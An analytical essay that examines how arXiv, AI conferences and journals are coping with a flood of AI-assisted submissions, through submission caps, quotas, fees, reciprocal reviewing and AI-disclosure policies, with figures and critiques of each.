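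Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40% a year over the next two years. Boboris (2026) explains arXiv's cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could produce separate papers, and moderators only had to hold back the few people who went far beyond it. That limit has gone. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

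Each paper may also take longer to check now. Data & Society reports that moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day now face fluent, well-referenced papers that they must read carefully to see that they lack substance.

Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Gault (2026), says that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv has also complained about thin papers of narrow scope, dense AI-written ones, and "salami papers", which are slices of a single study submitted separately.

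### What October's record shows

October's total was 4.4% higher than September's, but arXiv was growing so fast that October would probably have set a record anyway. It would have had about 41,500 submissions at the growth rate of the previous two years, or about 41,900 at the rate of the previous year. The actual total was slightly above both, so there is no sign of a large effect. A small effect would be hard to detect because monthly totals also depend on things like conference deadlines. ICLR's fell in mid-September, and authors often post a preprint around the time they submit.

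We should also expect a small effect on the total if Dietterich is right that few people cause the trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that 33,000 people submit one paper in a month, 1,500 submit two and 500 submit eight, which makes 40,000 papers. The cap blocks six papers from each of the 500, or 3,000 in all. If co-authors submit half of those instead, the total falls by 1,500, or just under 4%, which is about one month's growth.

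Moderators could still gain a lot in this example if the 500 people submitted most of the hopeless papers. The share of papers that moderators reject, the number of support tickets and the time an ordinary paper waits would all measure that better than the total number of submissions, which doesn't capture it. arXiv could also identify everyone who submitted more than two papers in September and count how many of their later papers arrived through a co-author's account. It would need several months of data, since an author with five finished papers in October can submit the third and fourth in November.

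### Does the cap ration science?

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objects that the amount of science entering the public record now depends on how much time volunteers have. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can go from question to result in days, and the people who work fastest reach the cap first. Avasthi proposes that arXiv use AI for moderation instead. Papers that link their claims to data, code and version histories would go through quickly, and software would check, for example, whether the statistics can be recalculated from the data.

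That is a reasonable long-term plan, and arXiv says it is working on better tools. But in the best test of such software described so far, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of projects without the fault, even though Luo and colleagues gave it full code and logs. Newer models should do better, but arXiv would have to find out how much better before relying on them. Until then, people have to read 40,000 papers a month.

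Avasthi's criticism of the cap's breadth is stronger. The cap applies to every field, although submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold since 2024 while those to the other categories have roughly doubled. Gault notes that arXiv's moderators could already limit individual submitters at their own discretion. A uniform rule spares them from justifying each decision, but it also restricts people who caused no problem. A lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, and so does a student posting thesis chapters.

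The cap delays most of these people by only a few weeks, and often not at all, because it counts only the person who submits the paper. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to have different members submit, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. A group of five can still submit ten papers a month, so the cap is strictest for people who work alone.

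Another arXiv rule makes this workaround harder for newcomers. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. Someone who wants ten accounts for generated papers now has to find an endorser for each. The rule doesn't hinder groups whose members are all established already.

Avasthi also worries that authors will hold back unusual work, such as a null result or an early finding, because a rejection uses up one of their two places. (A paper that its author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.) This is a real drawback, but counting rejections also makes the cap more selective than a fee. A researcher who posts two papers a year loses nothing of value when a rejection uses up a place, while someone with 50 generated papers waiting has a reason not to submit one that moderators will probably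 reject.

Boboris presents the cap as temporary, but Avasthi found no criteria for lifting it beyond a promise to monitor and adjust. arXiv could name a target at which it would raise the limit, such as a maximum average wait for a moderator's decision.

### Refusing a type of paper

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles, surveys and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. It said this was because language models had made such papers easy to produce, but it gave no figures.

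In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and other papers. They then estimated how much of each group was machine-written, using both Pangram and the mixture method. Neither method can distinguish generated text from heavily edited text. The table shows their results for computer science papers from 2025.

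| | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers posted | about 12,000 | about 141,000 |
| Share whose abstract Pangram flagged | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Share whose full text Pangram also flagged | 26% | 16% |
| Mixture method, abstracts | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Estimated number with a flagged abstract | 4,783 | 26,801 |

(The last figure may be too low, since 23.3% of 141,000 is nearly 33,000.)

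arXiv was right that machine text is more common in reviews. But reviews made up only about 8% of the papers and about 15% of those with flagged abstracts. If the rule had kept out every review in 2025, at least 85% of the flagged papers would have remained, and arXiv would have lost more than 6,000 reviews that Pangram did not flag. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

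They could study only papers that arXiv had posted, because their requests for data on all submissions were unsuccessful. If moderators had already been rejecting large numbers of generated surveys, these figures would not include that work, so the case for the rule is somewhat better than the table suggests. But the rule would have to save much more time than the table suggests to make a visible difference to arXiv's workload. Total submissions in September 2026 were about 55% higher than in September 2025, so any time the rule saved has since gone to other papers.

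The rule also affects some fields much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4% in Computer Vision. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, since authors can still post these papers once a journal or conference has accepted them. But peer review often takes months, and a paper about how schools should respond to a new AI system may be out of date by then.

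The study covers papers that arXiv posted up to mid-December 2025, so it estimates what the rule would affect and does not measure its actual effect. The same method could now measure that effect by comparing the share of reviews in each category before and after the rule.

### Author quotas at conferences

Conferences began limiting submissions well before arXiv did. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2025 limits at several large AI conferences.

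| Conference | Papers allowed per author | In force since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR and ICCV (computer vision) | 25 | 2025 |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | 10 | 2023 |
| WSDM (web search and data mining) | 10 | 2021 |
| IJCAI (artificial intelligence) | 8 | 2021, with other limits from 2018 |
| KDD (data mining) | 7 | 2024 |

These quotas count every paper on which a person is an author, so co-authors can't get around them by taking turns to submit. ICLR's new limit of 20 papers for 2027 and CVPR's limit of 25 are so high that they affect only extremely prolific people. At ICLR's average of 3.9 reviews per paper, one person who submitted 25 papers would take up nearly 100 reviews.

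No conference seems to have measured how its quota affected the number of submissions. AAAI had limited authors to ten papers each since 2023 and still had 22,977 papers to review for its 2026 meeting. It might have had more without the limit, but a quota evidently does not stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

Submission limits can hurt people who follow them. Suppose a conference allows 25 papers per author and a professor submits 26, each with a different student who has no other submission. Whichever paper the conference rejects, a student who followed the rule loses their only one. Cao and colleagues call an outcome ideal if everyone over the limit keeps exactly the permitted number of papers and everyone else keeps all of theirs. They prove that an ideal outcome is always possible with one or two authors in total, but not always with three or more. The simplest case where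 it is impossible has a limit of one paper and a professor with two, each written with a different student.

When a conference can choose which of an author's excess papers to reject, the usual procedure may choose badly. Several conferences reject whatever an author registers after reaching the limit, so a student's only paper can be rejected because it was registered last. Cao and colleagues propose measuring each author's loss as the share of their papers that the conference rejects. Suppose a professor has eleven papers under a limit of ten, and one of them is a student's only paper. The professor loses 1/11 whichever paper is rejected, but the student loses everything if it is the shared paper and nothing if it is another.

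Software would search for the set of rejections that harms authors least. Minimising the loss of the worst-hit author is NP-hard, meaning no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Standard software can easily minimise the total loss over all authors.

The proposal would protect students, but it would also give prolific groups a reason to add a junior author with no other submission to each paper, because the conference would spare those papers. Cao and colleagues do not seem to address this. A simpler remedy is for the submission system to refuse the 26th registration, so that the professor has to choose before the deadline. One student may still lose out, but someone who knows the papers would make the choice, and the student would have time to find another venue.

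### Thin slices and shared penalties

ICML introduced a policy for its 2026 conference to address "thinly sliced contributions", which *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) defines as large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Under this policy, all papers that an author submits to ICML count as prior work for one another. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other in the main text, and the authors must attach anonymous copies for the reviewers.

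ICML's policy on related submissions reduces the reward for slicing one study into several papers. Reviewers normally judge four slices of a study as four new contributions, because none of them has appeared anywhere yet. Under the policy, they judge the fourth by what it adds to the other three. This works whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and an author whose papers are really different loses only a paragraph of space. But reviewers have to look at the attached papers to apply the policy, so it adds to their work in the short term. It also relies on authors to say which of their submissions are related, since reviewers in a double-blind process cannot see which papers share an author.

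If a paper breaks the policy, ICML may desk-reject every submission by any of its authors, including those who did not know about the breach. It may impose the same penalty for low-quality AI-generated papers, hidden instructions to AI reviewers and collusion. The chairs say they want group leaders to supervise the papers submitted under their names.

How much this penalty deters someone depends on what else they have submitted. At an acceptance rate of 27%, a group leader with ten papers would lose 2.7 acceptances on average, while someone whose only submission is a generated paper would lose next to nothing beyond that paper. The penalty therefore works best on established groups and on people who submit in bulk under one name. It harms innocent co-authors in the same way as ICML's rejections over reviewers' use of AI, but it can harm more of them, because each of the leader's ten papers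 has other authors too.

### Reviewing as the price of submitting

ICML also required authors to nominate a qualified reciprocal reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers to serve as a reviewer, area chair or other organiser, with some exceptions. Reviewers and area chairs who neglect the work can have all their own submissions rejected. These rules address the problem that authors can get reviews without giving anything in return.

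ICLR 2026 had a reciprocal reviewing rule, and its pool of reviewers grew by 18% while submissions grew by 68%. The rule may have prevented a worse shortage, but the number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of papers. At ICML, hidden markers caught 506 reviewers, of whom 398 (79%) were reciprocal reviewers for a current submission. People who have to review may cut corners more often than volunteers. But if about 79% of all ICML reviewers were reciprocal, the two groups behaved alike. ICML could settle the question by publishing that share.

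Some conferences also charge for submissions. IJCAI-ECAI 2026 set a fee of $100 per paper, with the proceeds set aside for its reviewers, and waived it for any paper whose authors had no other submission to the conference. The exemption lets most newcomers submit free, while the total charge rises with the number of papers. But a student's only paper loses the exemption if the supervisor has a second one, so co-authorship causes trouble here too, although $100 is a much smaller loss than a desk rejection. Somebody with ten generated papers could avoid the fee by putting each under a different name.

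At four reviews of two hours each, a $100 fee comes to $12.50 per hour of reviewing. This is well below what the reviewers' time is worth, so authors still get most of the service free. But $100 is probably more than it costs to generate a paper, so the fee greatly increases the cost of submitting a generated one.

Good evidence on how fees affect submissions is hard to find. Many economics and finance journals have charged submission fees for decades, so a discipline can function with them. But this does not show whether fees deter weak papers, because a journal's reputation also affects what authors send it. Comparing IJCAI's submissions per author before and after the fee would be more informative if no other rule changed at the same time. Even then, some of the papers IJCAI lost would presumably have gone to other conferences, as Fourie's analysis of journal fees predicts.

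### Asking authors to declare their use of AI

Journals rely mainly on disclosure. Of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu classified in January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. Yet only 76 of the papers they searched, about 0.1%, disclosed any AI help with the writing.

The figure is low partly because He and Bu counted statements only in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Their own survey found that many journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references, and a few want it in a cover letter or the submission form, so some authors who followed the rules will be missing from the 76. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Two-thirds of the papers with a statement appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had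 a policy, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, although journals publish very different numbers of papers.

Authors have little to gain from disclosing AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that stigma may explain why they don't, and He and Bu suggest that authors fear closer scrutiny or a biased review. They add that many authors may not know the rules or may be unsure which uses count. Bradford, writing in The Scientist, quotes a critic, Glynn, who blames journals for some of this uncertainty. Publishers often exempt "light editing" without saying where it ends, and Glynn wants them to remove the ambiguity and more quickly retract papers with clearly improper AI use.

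He and Bu's finding that AI text grew at similar rates in journals with and without policies held across fields, countries and publishing models, and with other detection methods. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing, so authors could add to the growth without breaking the rules. He and Bu accept that the policies are probably not meant to prevent AI use. Since most journals never tried to stop the growth, the disclosure rate is the more relevant measure.

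The comparison also depends on when each journal adopted its policy, which He and Bu did not know. Between January and October 2025, the number of journals requiring disclosure rose by nearly 800, mostly because journals without a policy adopted one. Some journals in the "with" group had presumably adopted theirs only shortly before January. Papers take months to go from submission to publication, so many of those compared must have been written before their journal had a policy.

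Wang raised these points in *PNAS*, where the study appeared. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) answers that the study did not aim to estimate the causal effect of each journal's policy. The question was whether the present system of policies had produced either restraint or openness, and the reply says the evidence shows that it has not. That fairly describes the outcome up to mid-2025, but it leaves open whether disclosure would have been even rarer without the policies, or whether a stricter version would work.

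The missing dates are the main obstacle to finding out. With them, a researcher could compare each journal in the months before and after its policy with journals that adopted theirs later. Journals could also try different rules. A form that requires every author to say which tools they used would probably bring in more statements than a sentence in the instructions, because authors couldn't skip the question. They could still lie, but signing a false statement is much harder than saying nothing.

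### Paying reviewers and counting fewer papers

Reforms of reviewers' pay and academic careers are still mostly proposals. ICML gave free registration to the top 25% of its 2026 reviewers, which rewards careful reviewing, whereas a flat payment would reward any review. Paying every reviewer $50 an hour would cost $390 per submission, assuming 3.9 reviews of two hours each, or about $7.6 million for a conference the size of ICLR 2026. To recover this from authors, a conference would have to charge nearly four times IJCAI's fee for every submission.

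Modest payments may not bring in many more reviewers. In a trial at Critical Care Medicine, a medical journal, 53% of invited reviewers accepted when offered $250, compared with 48% when offered nothing. The paid reviews were no better. The gain would help editors who struggle to find reviewers, but it is far too small to offset a 68% rise in submissions. The result may not apply to machine learning conferences, where many reviewers are students, to whom $250 means more than it does to a senior doctor.

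Reducing the reward for publishing would address the problem before papers are submitted. Al-Hashimi's proposals for universities have a precedent among funders, some of which already limit what they count. Since 2010, the DFG, Germany's main research funder, has restricted how many publications applicants may list. Such a limit should make publishing many papers less valuable without reducing the value of a good one.

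Gartenberg and colleagues linked the growth of AI-heavy submissions to business schools' focus on ranked journals, but that link doesn't show what happens when an institution stops counting papers. The DFG's limit also began long before language models and covers only applications to the DFG itself. A researcher who lists a handful of papers for the DFG may submit a complete list when applying for a professorship, and if the hiring committee counts papers, the researcher still benefits from publishing more.
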